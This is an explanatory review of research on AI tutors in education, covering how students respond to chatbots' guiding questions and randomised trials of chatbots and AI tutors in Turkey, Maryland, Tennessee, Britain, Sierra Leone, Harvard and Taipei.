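A developer can instruct a chatbot to ask questions, but students don't have to answer them. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* measured both sides of the conversation. GPT-5 mini scored each chatbot message from 1 (tells the student the answer) to 5 (asks a precise question and leaves the thinking to the student). A high score therefore means less direct help, the opposite of a high help level. It also scored each student message from 1 (follows the tutor) to 5 (rejects the tutor's approach). The researchers converted the student's average score into what they call uptake:

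uptake = (3 − average score) / 2

Uptake runs from 1, when the student always follows the tutor, to −1, when the student always overrides it.

| Collection of conversations | Tutor | Student | Scaffolding | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | human | simulated | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| MathTutorBench | human | mixed | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| QATD2k | human | real | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS | chatbot | simulated | 3.60 | 0.59 |
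| CoMTA, selected chats with Khan Academy's tutor | chatbot | real | 4.05 | 0.68 |
| RECIPE4U, English writing | chatbot | real | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| StemChat, university self-study | chatbot | real | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| StudyChat | chatbot | real | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat, university maths | chatbot | real | 1.41 | −0.07 |

The first four collections are benchmarks, and their students mostly cooperate. Uptake was much lower with every deployed chatbot except CoMTA, which contains examples chosen to show effective use. The researchers suggest that people feel free to ignore a chatbot because they don't risk seeming rude. That is plausible, since the real children in QATD2k followed their human tutors about as closely as the simulated students did. But the four deployed chatbots with low uptake all served university students, who started the conversations themselves, so the kind of tutor isn't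 the only difference.

Chatbots that scaffolded more tended to get somewhat more uptake, with rank correlations of about 0.3 within both groups of deployed chatbots. This does not show that better questions lead to more uptake, because a student's behavior can affect both scores. In one StemChat conversation, the chatbot kept asking guiding questions until the student demanded the answer and it gave in, which lowered both its scaffolding and uptake scores.

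Low uptake can also be a good sign. In an example from the scoring instructions, a chatbot asks whether a student remembers how to calculate one part of a physics formula, and the student asks for the general formula instead. This message gets a 4, equivalent to an uptake of −0.5, although the student has identified exactly what they need to know. The paper distinguishes asking for just enough help to stay in control of the task, as this student does, from handing over the whole task. The study did not measure learning, so it did not test the argument that ignoring a tutor's question can be good for a student.

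Strict questioning may provoke more resistance from students. Kobler and colleagues compared two tutors that the same biochemistry students used one after the other. The first gave an answer when pressed, while the second asked only guiding questions until the student showed understanding. Resistance to guidance rose from 0.16 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, though conversations also got longer. Students used the second tutor later in the term, and almost 60% of that use was in a single exam week, so exam pressure may explain part of the increase.

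Hashmi and Rebello (2026), in *A bottom-up taxonomy of student discourse with a Socratic AI physics tutor*, found that many student messages left the tutor to decide how to approach the problem. This is another way for students to avoid the work, and they can do it while still answering every question the tutor asks.

### Newer models

GPT-4o-mini is an old and fairly weak model. *StudentBench* (2026) gives some idea of how newer ones behave, although its models tutored people for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, instead of answering ordinary homework questions. Software searched the transcripts for fixed patterns, and the table shows the percentage of sessions that contained each one.

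| Tutor | Asked for an attempt early on | Asked the student to explain | Checked the student's reasoning | Gave a long solution after a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 85% | 82% | 69% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 47% | 11% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85% | 52% | 11% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59% | 86% | 27% | 41% |
| Human tutors, speaking | 10% | 62% | 63% | 36% |

Claude and the GPT models usually asked the student for an attempt, but in most sessions they also gave a long solution after the student replied. GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini behaved very similarly, while models from different companies differed a lot. This suggests the developer's choices matter more than size here. However, a search for fixed patterns can miss good teaching that is worded in unfamiliar ways.

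Instructions can also reduce answer-giving. *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) examined a cybersecurity tutor whose developers had told it to teach by asking questions. Only 14.5% of its final replies gave a solution. This figure is not directly comparable with StudyChat's 55%, which leaves out final replies.

AI companies have far larger logs but publish little about what their chatbots say to students. In 2025 Anthropic classified 47% of 574,740 academic conversations with Claude as direct requests, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*. Computer science students made up 38.6% of the users but 5.4% of American students.

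OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports that Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages about schoolwork in the busiest weeks. Worldwide, people test themselves in up to 70 million conversations a week, and 58% of these include the learner's own attempt. But OpenAI selected those conversations because they showed signs of self-testing, so we can infer little from the percentage about ordinary homework help. The company acknowledges that it does not yet know how often students are practising productively and how often they just want a quick answer.

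## Trials of chatbots that give answers

Unlike the StudyChat logs, a randomised trial can show what students would have learned if the chatbot had given them fewer complete solutions. Researchers assign students or classes to different kinds of help by chance, so the groups differ only by luck at the start, and then compare their results.

### One model in two tutors

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes probably the best-known trial, which took place at a large high school in Turkey. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes, from Grades 9 to 11, had four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on a set of problems and then took an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

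The three groups of classes differed only in the practice period. One group had textbooks and notes. A second also had an ordinary chat with GPT-4, whose system prompt contained the current problem and an instruction to act as a tutor. The third had a guarded tutor, which used the same model and chat window. Its prompt also contained a correct solution, common mistakes, teachers' advice on feedback, and an instruction to give hints without giving away the answer.

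Each AI group's score in the table is the average score of the group with only books and notes, plus the AI group's estimated difference from that group. The estimates adjust for students' earlier grades, their teachers and a few other things.

| Group | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| Ordinary chat | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

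Students who used the ordinary chat scored 48% higher than the first group in practice but 17% lower in the exam, a loss of about 0.2 standard deviations (SD). Those who used the guarded tutor scored 127% higher than the first group in practice and about the same in the exam.

Both AI groups used GPT-4, so general capability cannot explain why one did worse in the exam. The difference must come from the instructions and the material that teachers added. The ordinary chat's prompt also told the model to be a tutor, so that instruction alone was evidently not enough.

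The guarded tutor removed the harm and more than doubled its students' practice scores, but those students did no better on the exam than students who used books and notes. A plausible reason is over-scaffolding, in which good hints can help a student finish a problem that the student still can't start alone. The 95% confidence interval for the guarded tutor's effect on the exam runs from about −3 to +2 percentage points, so a small benefit, like the one in a later trial of Khanmigo, remains possible.

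The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial did not measure how much students remembered later. The students with only books and notes also had no laptops, which might have changed how they worked and distorted their comparison with the AI groups. This would not affect the comparison between the two AI tutors.

### Wrong answers or missing practice

The ordinary GPT-4 chat often made mistakes in maths. Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of the 57 practice problems, and it answered correctly 51% of the time. The reasoning was wrong in 42% of its replies, and another 8% had only arithmetic errors. The students may therefore have done badly in the exam because the chat taught them wrong methods, rather than because it did their practice for them.

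To find out, the researchers compared problems that GPT-4 usually got right with problems it usually got wrong. Let L be the share of its answers to a problem with a logical error and A the share with an arithmetic error. Their estimates of the ordinary chat's effect, in percentage points, work out to

effect on practice score = 36.2 − 44.8 × L − 49.2 × A

effect on exam score = −3.5 − 2.9 × L − 9.9 × A

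At GPT-4's average error rates, L = 0.42 and A = 0.08, these give a gain of about 13 points in practice and a loss of about 5.5 in the exam, close to the main results. With no errors, the gain would be 36 points and the loss 3.5. GPT-4's mistakes made the ordinary chat much less useful during practice, but they explain only about 2 of the 5.5 points lost in the exam. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students did worse in the exam mainly because they had used the chatbot as a crutch.

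They are probably right, but the estimate of −3.5 is imprecise. Its standard error is 2.7, so a chatbot that made no mistakes might have done no harm. The problems also differed in ways other than GPT-4's accuracy. Students with only books and notes did better on exam problems when GPT-4 had reasoned badly about the matching practice problem, so the problems that were hard for GPT-4 were not the ones students struggled with.

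The guarded tutor doesn't settle the question either, because it differed from the ordinary chat in two ways. It had the correct solution and instructions not to reveal it. An ordinary chat without errors would have raised practice scores by about as much as the guarded tutor did, which suggests that the tutor's lead in practice came mostly from its accuracy. To find out what protected students in the exam, the researchers would have needed another group whose chatbot had the solutions and was free to give them away.

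### Reading and research with a chatbot

A chatbot can also save students work when they are reading rather than solving problems. Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of LLM use and note-taking on reading comprehension and memory*, compared a chatbot with note-taking in a randomised experiment. According to one of the team in Schools Week, more than 400 students at seven English secondary schools each studied two short history passages. They read one with a language model's help and took notes on the other, either with or without the model. Three days later they took a test on both.

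Students learned more from taking notes, with or without the chatbot, than from using the chatbot alone, according to slides from Cambridge International. The chatbot was available in two of these three conditions, so the difference between those two must have come from what students did while they had it. The three-day delay before the test also makes this a better test of memory than the exam in Turkey.

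Every student read with a chatbot, notes or both, so the experiment shows that using a chatbot is worse than taking notes, but does not show whether it is worse than simply reading. *Turning Errors into Successes* groups this trial with the Turkish one, as cases of students asking for answers and learning less. The description fits the Turkish trial better, because a student who asks about an unfamiliar word in a history passage is not skipping the work like one who asks for the answer to a maths problem.

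An earlier experiment, by Stadler and colleagues in 2024, had people research a topic online with either ChatGPT or a search engine. According to *More polished, not necessarily more learned*, the ChatGPT users reported less mental effort, but the search-engine users seemed to engage with the research in more depth. Sifting through search results may have made people compare sources, which ChatGPT did for them. Deeper research does not always lead to more knowledge later, so the experiment is evidence of how a chatbot changes people's work but only indirect evidence about learning.

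### Solutions that do teach

Showing people solutions can help them learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on maths problems with worked solutions written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors or no help. The ChatGPT group gained 17%, compared with 1.85% for the group without help. Only the ChatGPT group had a statistically significant gain over no help, but the difference between the ChatGPT and human tutor groups was not significant.

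That comparison group was weaker than the one in Turkey, where the students without AI had books, notes and a teacher's review of the topic. People with no help at all have little to learn from when they get stuck. Contractor and Reyes found that ordinary access to AI also helped undergraduates, with more lasting benefits for those who used it as a tutor. So giving answers seems to do harm mainly when it replaces practice that students would otherwise have done, and can help when they would otherwise stay stuck.

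### A college assistant that few students used

The University of Maryland tested an AI study assistant before deciding whether to offer it to all 40,000 of its students. Barshay (2026) reports in *Same researcher, opposite results* that 15 professors, chosen at random from 30, added it to their courses in autumn 2025, while the other 15 taught without it. The trial included 2,379 undergraduates.

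*The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials selected by the instructor. Instructors could set it to give direct answers or to guide students in a tutoring mode. Of the students' requests, 73.8% sought information, explanations or solutions. Only 11.3% involved practice or test preparation, and 0.7% asked for feedback on the student's own work.

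Final grades were 0.37 SD lower in sections with access to the assistant than in sections of the same course without it. Students with access were also active on the course website on fewer days (by 0.51 SD) and took part in fewer online activities, such as quizzes and discussions (by 0.90 SD). Across all the courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower with access, which just misses the usual standard for statistical significance. The estimated losses were more than twice as large for students who were the first in their family to attend college.

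Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that effects this large are not believable, because only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant. About 40% of those opened it just once. If the assistant affected only the students who used it, then

effect on users = effect of access / share of students who used it

Dividing the same-course figure for grades by the share of users gives −0.37 / 0.15, or about −2.5 SD. An effect that large would put an average student below 99% of the class, often after a single session. The same calculation for online activities gives −6 SD, which is absurd. The share of users may have been different in the same-course sections, but it would have to be several times higher for these effects to be plausible.

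The assistant must therefore have affected students who never opened it, or something else lowered the grades. Adding an official AI tool to a course might suggest to students that AI is acceptable and lead them to use ChatGPT, and Liu and colleagues stress that their results depend on the wider use of AI at the university. The lower grades could also be due to chance, because the trial randomised only 30 instructors. A few strict graders in one group could shift the average grade, and students whose instructor sets fewer online quizzes will complete fewer.

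Bartanen also objects to calling the assistant a tutor. It gave direct answers by default, and only two instructors had the tutoring mode on at the end of the term. The trial is therefore relevant to answer-giving, but too few students received answers for it to show much about how answers affect learning. The university's provost told Palmer (2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*) that the study had no clear findings, and the wider rollout is on hold.

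Other trials suggest that the effect on engagement could be smaller. In *The Double-Edged Sword of AI*, Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte (2025) randomly assigned chatbots to 2,440 secondary students. A generic chatbot lowered the share of course modules that students completed by 5.0 percentage points, while one tailored to the curriculum raised it by 9.7 points. Being offered the tailored chatbot also raised immediate test scores, but only by 0.06 SD.

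*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports an estimated effect on engagement of −0.07 SD (95% confidence interval −0.35 to 0.20). A fall as large as Maryland's 0.90 SD is far outside that range. This makes the Maryland result look less typical but does not refute it, because the two trials used different tools and measured engagement differently.

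### Why students misjudge what they have learned

The students in Turkey misjudged how the chatbots had affected them. Those with the ordinary chat did worse in the exam but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those with the guarded tutor did not do significantly better than they would have without it, but thought they had.

People tend to judge how well they know something by how easily it comes to them. This works fairly well for a student working alone, because getting stuck is a warning. A fluent explanation removes that warning but may not fill the gap in knowledge. A student who reads that 0.4 is larger than 0.35 because 0.4 is the same as 0.40 can agree with every step and feel that decimals now make sense. But following a step is much easier than thinking of it, and the student will find out whether they can do more than follow only by trying a problem without help.

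Practice scores can mislead students in the same way. Students with the guarded tutor had just scored more than twice as high as they would have without it, and they had no way to tell how much of that score came from the hints. It was reasonable for them to expect to do well on the exam.

Students can also dislike the effort that helps them learn. The English students learned more from taking notes than from using the chatbot alone, but they found it more demanding and a worse experience. The Cambridge International slides call note-taking a desirable difficulty, the psychologists' term for something that makes study harder but improves learning, and point out that students typically don't recognise the benefit and tend to avoid the effort. However, the English students rated using notes and the chatbot together as a better experience than using the chatbot alone, even though they found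 it more demanding.

People can misjudge their work even while using AI. An opinion column from WBUR (2026) describes an experiment with 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. People who used AI scored three points higher on average than people who didn't, but overestimated their scores by about four points. They misjudged their performance rather than their learning, but the cause may be similar if a well-written wrong answer feels as convincing as a right one.

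Surveys of engagement and confidence are therefore a poor substitute for an exam. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* also describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement than before but scored lower on a test than students who used traditional methods. In UMass Amherst's *One Class Used AI, One Didn't. Their Exam Scores Were the Same*, a section of 29 economics students allowed structured use of AI became more engaged and confident but did not score higher on exams. That study compared only two sections and did not assign students at random, so it is weak evidence by itself.

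This is a problem for developers who train chatbots on people's preferences. Replacing paid raters with real students would not solve it if students also mistake a session that goes smoothly for one that helps them learn.

### Would a stronger model have helped?

None of these trials randomly assigned students to a weaker or a stronger model. The Turkish trial shows that instructions and teachers' material can matter a great deal when the model stays the same, but it doesn't show that the model is unimportant. Giving the guarded tutor the correct solutions also made it, in effect, much better at math on those 57 problems.

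The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and studies that used ChatGPT-4, although the newer version reasons better. The paper suggests that the tasks rarely needed more than the older version could do. But the studies differed in many other ways, both versions are now old, and a real difference could easily be too small for this kind of comparison to detect.

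A chatbot that gets half of its answers wrong cannot provide reliable worked solutions, but current models are far more accurate in school maths. If the estimates from Turkey held for a model that made no mistakes, the ordinary chat would raise practice scores by 36 points instead of 13 and would still lower exam scores slightly. Greater accuracy would then mostly widen the gap between students' scores with the chatbot and their scores alone, and students would have even less reason to suspect a problem.

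That extrapolates from differences between problems, not between models. A proper test would take a small and a large model from one family, give each an ordinary prompt and a guarded one, and randomly assign students to the four combinations. If the large model helped only with the guarded prompt, greater capability would benefit students only when the tutor makes them do the work, and could even harm them otherwise.

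## Trials of AI tutors that ask questions or choose practice

The guarded tutor in Turkey avoided the harm that the ordinary chat did, but its students learned no more than students with books and notes. Later trials tested more active tutors. In some trials, the tutor starts a conversation as soon as a student makes a mistake, and in one, software also chooses the next problem. Most of these trials found some benefit, but estimates range from under 0.1 SD to more than 1 SD, and the tutor's questions are only one possible reason for the spread.

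### Questions after every mistake

*Turning Errors into Successes* reports an experiment by Michael Asher, Meng Cao and Paulo Carvalho of Carnegie Mellon University. They recruited 400 American adults online, all of whom had just failed to write an equation for a simple problem. In the problem, a farmer has 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular field, and the side along a river needs no fence, so one correct answer is x + 2y = 200. The participants then practised on three related problems, in which the fence had a gate, had internal dividers or was made of two materials with different prices.

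Everyone had to attempt a problem before getting help, and the researchers randomly assigned the kind of help. Some people saw only the correct equation. Others also saw a standard explanation and a diagram. A third group got the same explanation and, if they had made an error, two or three sentences about it from Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. The rest chatted with the same model, which acted as a tutor. It had the correct equation and an instruction to guide them to it with questions, and it gave the answer only if they had not found it after six replies.

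One participant worked on a problem about enclosing a play yard for dogs with 500 feet of fencing, leaving a 10-foot gap for a gate in one of the sides of length x. The correct equation is 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, but the participant wrote x + 2y = 500. The tutor simplified the problem by asking for the perimeter of a yard with no gate, and the participant gave 2x + 2y. It then asked how the gate would change the amount of fencing. The participant said they had removed one x because they didn't need that side.

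That reply revealed the misconception that a side with a gate needs no fence. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the entire side or just 10 feet of it, and the participant wrote the correct equation. This is a good example of scaffolding, although the tutor's last message also mentioned subtracting the 10-foot opening, which was nearly everything the participant still had to work out.

The tutor guided people to the right equation after 131 of their 206 errors, or 64%. Afterwards everyone took a test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, one resembled the river problem, and one combined several features.

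| Help after each attempt | Questions like the practice | Question like the river problem | Combined question | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct equation only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
| Standard explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Standard and personalised explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Tutor that asked questions | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

The researchers had predicted that the tutor would not improve learning, but on questions like the practice problems, its students scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the average of the two groups with written explanations. The p-value was 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference was partly due to the low score of the group with personalised explanations. The tutor's students scored 6 points higher than the group with the standard explanation, a difference that could easily be chance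 with about 100 people in each group.

On the other two questions, the tutor made no detectable difference. Its students also spent nearly twice as long practising, and the other groups might have caught up if they had spent another six minutes on more problems. Asher and his colleagues expect that the tutor would still work better for people with many gaps in their knowledge, but they have not tested this.

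Telling people exactly what they had done wrong did not help, and neither kind of written explanation worked reliably better than the equation alone. Lee and colleagues similarly found that simulated students did no better when their tutor had the right diagnosis. However, the personalised sentences were added to a full explanation, which may already have covered the error. The tutor's questions in the dog-yard conversation also depended on diagnosis, because the question about the gate would not have helped someone who had made a different mistake.

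People who received a written explanation or one from the tutor rated their feedback 0.45 SD more effective than people who saw only the equation did, but they did not score reliably higher on any part of the test. So these adults misjudged explanations much as the students in Turkey did. But they did not dislike the extra work of answering questions. The tutored group found the session more interesting and less frustrating than the groups with written explanations did. In the note-taking experiment, by contrast, the English students found the more effective method less pleasant.

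### A tutor that students seldom used

With many AI tutors, students have to ask for help. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) studied what happens in ordinary schools when students can ignore the tutor. Their trial covered two school years and 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where students who are behind in maths attend daily small-group sessions of 25 to 40 minutes.

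Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy exercises with Khanmigo, which would give hints and ask questions but not supply answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial lessons. In 14 of the 18 schools, those lessons included some maths software but no conversational tutor.

Students in the Khanmigo grades gained an extra 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, or about 0.06 SD a year with both years combined. The combined yearly estimate just misses the usual standard for statistical significance, but the gain per term meets it. These averages include students who stopped using the program because they caught up and left the sessions. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.14 SD for a student who took part throughout the second year.

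Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, writes in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that he wants to "anchor on" that last figure, 0.14. It is reasonable for a school that can keep students in the program, but it assumes that students who left kept no benefit, and it is too high if they kept some.

Even these gains may have had little to do with AI. Students in the Khanmigo grades practised on the platform for about 11 hours in the second year. An earlier study of Khan Academy without Khanmigo estimated a gain of 0.0047 SD per hour on average, and 0.0086 in the classrooms that used their time most efficiently. At those rates, 11 hours would produce a gain of 0.05 to 0.09 SD, a range that includes the second year's result. Human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 SD on average, but intensive programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student a year, compared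 with about $15 for this programme.

The records of 563 students from the second year suggest why the tutor added so little. Nearly all of them (96%) wrote to Khanmigo at least once. But the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. The messages themselves were mostly short:

| What students sent to Khanmigo | Share of messages |
|---|---|
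| A bare answer to one of its questions | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested request for help | 24.2% |
| A maths question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply, such as "idk", or a demand for the answer | 12.6% |
| Something unrelated, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

A student who answers a question with only "60" may still have thought hard about it, and Oreopoulos and Low acknowledge that they cannot tell careful answers from careless ones in their data. The low rate of use after mistakes is a clearer problem, because a tutor can't help with an error if the student never replies.

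In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo's chat window open automatically shortly after the page loaded, but the researchers detected no change in how often students wrote. A tutor probably has to respond to a particular mistake, and perhaps the student has to deal with that response before moving on.

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller experiment in the same district that tried something similar. It varied whether students had an AI tutor and whether they had to use it after mistakes. AI help made students more likely to get the next question right. Requiring three correct answers in a row did not by itself improve scores on a later test. Students who had both this requirement and AI help scored highest on that test, but the gain was only marginally significant and came mostly from material in the first exercise.

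### Google's trials in Britain and Sierra Leone

Google has tested its own tutors with students in two quite different settings. The first trial, of the company's tutoring model LearnLM, involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, describes this trial.

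When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, Eedi's platform automatically offered help. Some students got a hint that Eedi had written in advance for that wrong answer. The others chatted with either a human tutor or LearnLM, and a person checked every LearnLM message before it was sent. Eedi also gave LearnLM an explanation of the misconception behind the student's answer, so the model did not have to diagnose it.

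| Help | Right on a second try at the same question | Right on at least one later try in the unit | Right on the first question of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, checked by a human tutor | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |

The last column is the best measure of learning, because students faced a new topic without a tutor. On that measure, LearnLM led human tutors by 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The researchers estimated a probability of about 94% that LearnLM was better. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and a skilled person took part in the chats in both groups.

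The human tutors approved 76% of LearnLM's drafts with at most one or two characters changed, and found only five factual errors in 3,617 messages. The most common reason for their larger edits, accounting for 44% of them, was to adjust the pace so that students did not become exasperated. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after a student had lost patience. One tutor said it asked children to dig deeper into an answer they had already got right, when they just wanted to leave.

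Asking students to justify an answer can be excellent teaching but come at the wrong time. In this trial people corrected the timing, and LearnLM might have done worse without them. Oreopoulos and Low also note that the platform presented the tutor to students as human. Students seem to follow human tutors' questions more readily than chatbots', so the same messages might work less well if they were labelled as a chatbot's. Eedi announced a further randomised trial in the United States for 2026.

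In the second trial, nobody checked the chatbot's messages before students saw them. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports on 1,763 students in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Guided Learning, a feature of the Gemini chatbot, for about half of their maths lessons over eight weeks. Their teachers set each lesson's goals, wrote questions to start the conversations, put students in pairs at a tablet or computer, and led a discussion afterwards. The other classes had ordinary lessons from teachers who had received the same training.

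Students in the Gemini classes gained 0.26 SD more than the others (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49). According to the trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, 1,637 students took the final test, and attrition was unrelated to students' group.

The conversations were very unlike those in StudyChat. Scaffolding questions appeared in 76% of Gemini's messages and direct solutions in 2%, and students mainly wanted an answer in only 5% of conversations. Use was also far higher than in Tennessee, with the Gemini classes averaging about 15 hours over the trial, more than the 12 Google had requested. Google describes the treatment as a combination of Gemini, new devices, work in pairs and carefully structured lessons, so the trial cannot show how much of the gain came from Gemini.

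Students who started with stronger maths skills benefited more. The effect rose by 0.195 SD for each additional SD in starting score, so a student one SD above the average would gain about 0.45 SD and a student one SD below it only about 0.06 SD. A written conversation may be harder to use for students who read poorly or don't know what to ask, and Google suspects that motivation and literacy are among the main barriers.

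### AI tutors against good human teaching

According to Oreopoulos and Low's summary, Kestin and colleagues (2025) compared an AI tutor made specifically for a physics course with a well-designed active-learning class, a stronger alternative than ordinary lessons or written hints. Harvard undergraduates took one lesson in each format, in random order. On a test straight after the lesson, students had learned roughly twice as much with the AI tutor.

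According to the website Live in the Future, the trial had 194 students, the advantage was 0.73 to 1.3 standard deviations, and the AI lesson took 49 minutes instead of 60. These effects are very large, and differences between students are unlikely to explain them because every student took both kinds of lesson. But the trial covered only two lessons, and its tutor was built for that exact material. Harvard students are also unusually well prepared, and in Sierra Leone the stronger students gained most from an AI tutor.

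By contrast, the more recent *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published by Cambridge University Press & Assessment on 1 December 2026, reported that teaching maths with AI was fast and largely accurate, but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. This fits the idea that getting the maths right is only part of teaching it. It is also compatible with the British trial of LearnLM, in which human tutors supplied some of what the AI lacked, and with the Harvard result, which came from comparing AI with a class rather than a personal tutor.

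### Choosing the next problem

The tutors described so far mostly helped with problems that someone else had chosen. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could help more by choosing the problems itself. Their study is the five-month school trial that Adak and colleagues mention in their review, and two of its researchers also worked on the Turkish trial.

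The main analysis includes 770 students learning to program in Python at ten high schools in Taipei. All had the same lectures, problem bank and GPT-4o tutor. The tutor had access to the solution to each problem, but the researchers had instructed it not to give direct answers. Half of the students worked through a fixed sequence from easy to hard. For the other half, a program chose the difficulty of each problem from four levels.

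To choose the next problem well, the program needs to know how hard the student found the last one. Whether the student got it right is little help, because students had to solve each problem before moving on, and hardly anyone did so on the first try. The number of submissions is more informative, but some submissions only fix a typing mistake. The program therefore uses a language model to read a student's successive versions and count only those that changed the logic of the code.

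The program then uses this count to estimate how well the student started, how fast the student is improving and how good the student is likely to become. It keeps a collection of possible student profiles, based on an earlier pilot study, and gives each one a probability. Each profile predicts an average number of serious attempts, λ. The chance that a student with that profile needs n attempts follows the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts:

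P(n attempts) = λⁿ × e^(−λ) / n!

Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two profiles are possible and equally likely. A fast learner would need 2 serious attempts on average at this point, and a slow learner would need 5. The student needs 5. The formula gives a 3.6% chance of this for a fast learner and 17.5% for a slow one, so the probability that the student is a slow learner rises from 50% to

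0.175 / (0.175 + 0.036) ≈ 83%

This is the same use of Bayes' rule as in knowledge tracing, but with a count instead of a right or wrong answer.

Finally, the program simulates many possible sequences of problems, finds the one that should leave the student performing best, and assigns only the first problem in it. After the student solves that problem, the program updates the probabilities and plans again. It bases its first guess about each student on a survey, results on earlier topics and the quality of the student's conversations with the tutor.

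At the end of the course, students took a written exam without digital devices. Those who had adaptive practice scored 0.15 SD higher (p < 0.05). Chung and colleagues equate this to six to nine months of schooling, although one of the researchers told Knowledge at Wharton that the conversion is hard to make precisely. Students who were new to Python gained 0.22 SD, while those with experience gained almost nothing.

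Both groups completed about the same number of problems, so the gain did not come from doing more of them. The adaptive group spent more time and made more attempts, and a statistical analysis attributed nearly all of the gain to this extra engagement. Because the researchers did not assign engagement at random, they caution that the link may not be causal.

Harder problems are another possible explanation, since the adaptive group got harder ones on average. Chung and colleagues argue against it because harder problems helped only students who already knew some Python in their pilot study, while the students who gained in the main trial were beginners. Their argument is sensible, but the evidence is thin because the pilot analysis included only 28 students.

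The Hechinger Report notes that the students had all volunteered. The main analysis also excludes 277 of the 1,047 participants, for reasons such as dropping out or suspected cheating. Neither fact should favour one group over the other, as the researchers found no significant difference in dropout. But the program might help students less if they didn't choose to take part.

### Why some trials found larger gains

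The table sets the main estimates beside two things that could explain the differences between them.

| Trial | What brought students to the AI | What the comparison group had | Estimated benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fencing equations | The tutor replied after every attempt | Written explanations | 0.24 SD on practised skills |
| Khanmigo | Mostly the student's own choice | Usual remedial lessons | 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year |
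| LearnLM in Britain | A chat opened after a wrong answer | A human tutor | 5.5 points on the next topic, uncertain |
| Gemini in Sierra Leone | The teacher's lesson plan | Ordinary lessons | 0.26 SD |
| Physics at Harvard | A complete lesson with the tutor | A class with active learning | 0.73 to 1.3 SD |
| Python in Taipei | Required homework, with the tutor optional | The same tutor and a fixed sequence | 0.15 SD |

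The smallest benefit came from the trial in which students mostly had to decide for themselves to use the AI. The companion experiment in Tennessee gives some support to the idea that a tutor should step in unasked, but the trials also used different tests, which may explain part of the difference in benefit. The adults in the fencing experiment answered questions very like the ones they had practised a few minutes earlier, and even then the benefit disappeared on slightly different questions. The Tennessee students took a broad maths test at the end of each term, and nearly any kind of teaching will look weaker on a test like that.

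More use does not guarantee more learning, either. Oreopoulos and Low describe an earlier study of literacy software in American elementary schools, where human tutors encouraged children to use the program. The children used it more, but their reading did not improve.

Requiring students to try a question before they get help may also help them learn. The fencing and LearnLM tutors spoke to students only after they had tried a question, whereas the students in Turkey could ask for help before trying anything. Asher and his colleagues argue that any tutor that lets students get help before an attempt should undermine learning. But in Contractor and Reyes's trial, undergraduates who could use AI however they liked scored 0.28 SD higher straight afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later. An attempt may matter more when the aim is to practise a skill than when it is to understand something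 new. None of these trials varied the requirement by itself, so its separate effect is unknown.

Teachers prepared the lessons in Sierra Leone and the hints for the guarded tutor in Turkey. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, instructors planned their own uses of AI and explained why those uses should work. The analysis of learning covered 4,768 students and excluded ten classes in which students could have used AI during the assessments, so the positive result is unlikely to reflect a chatbot's help on the assessments.

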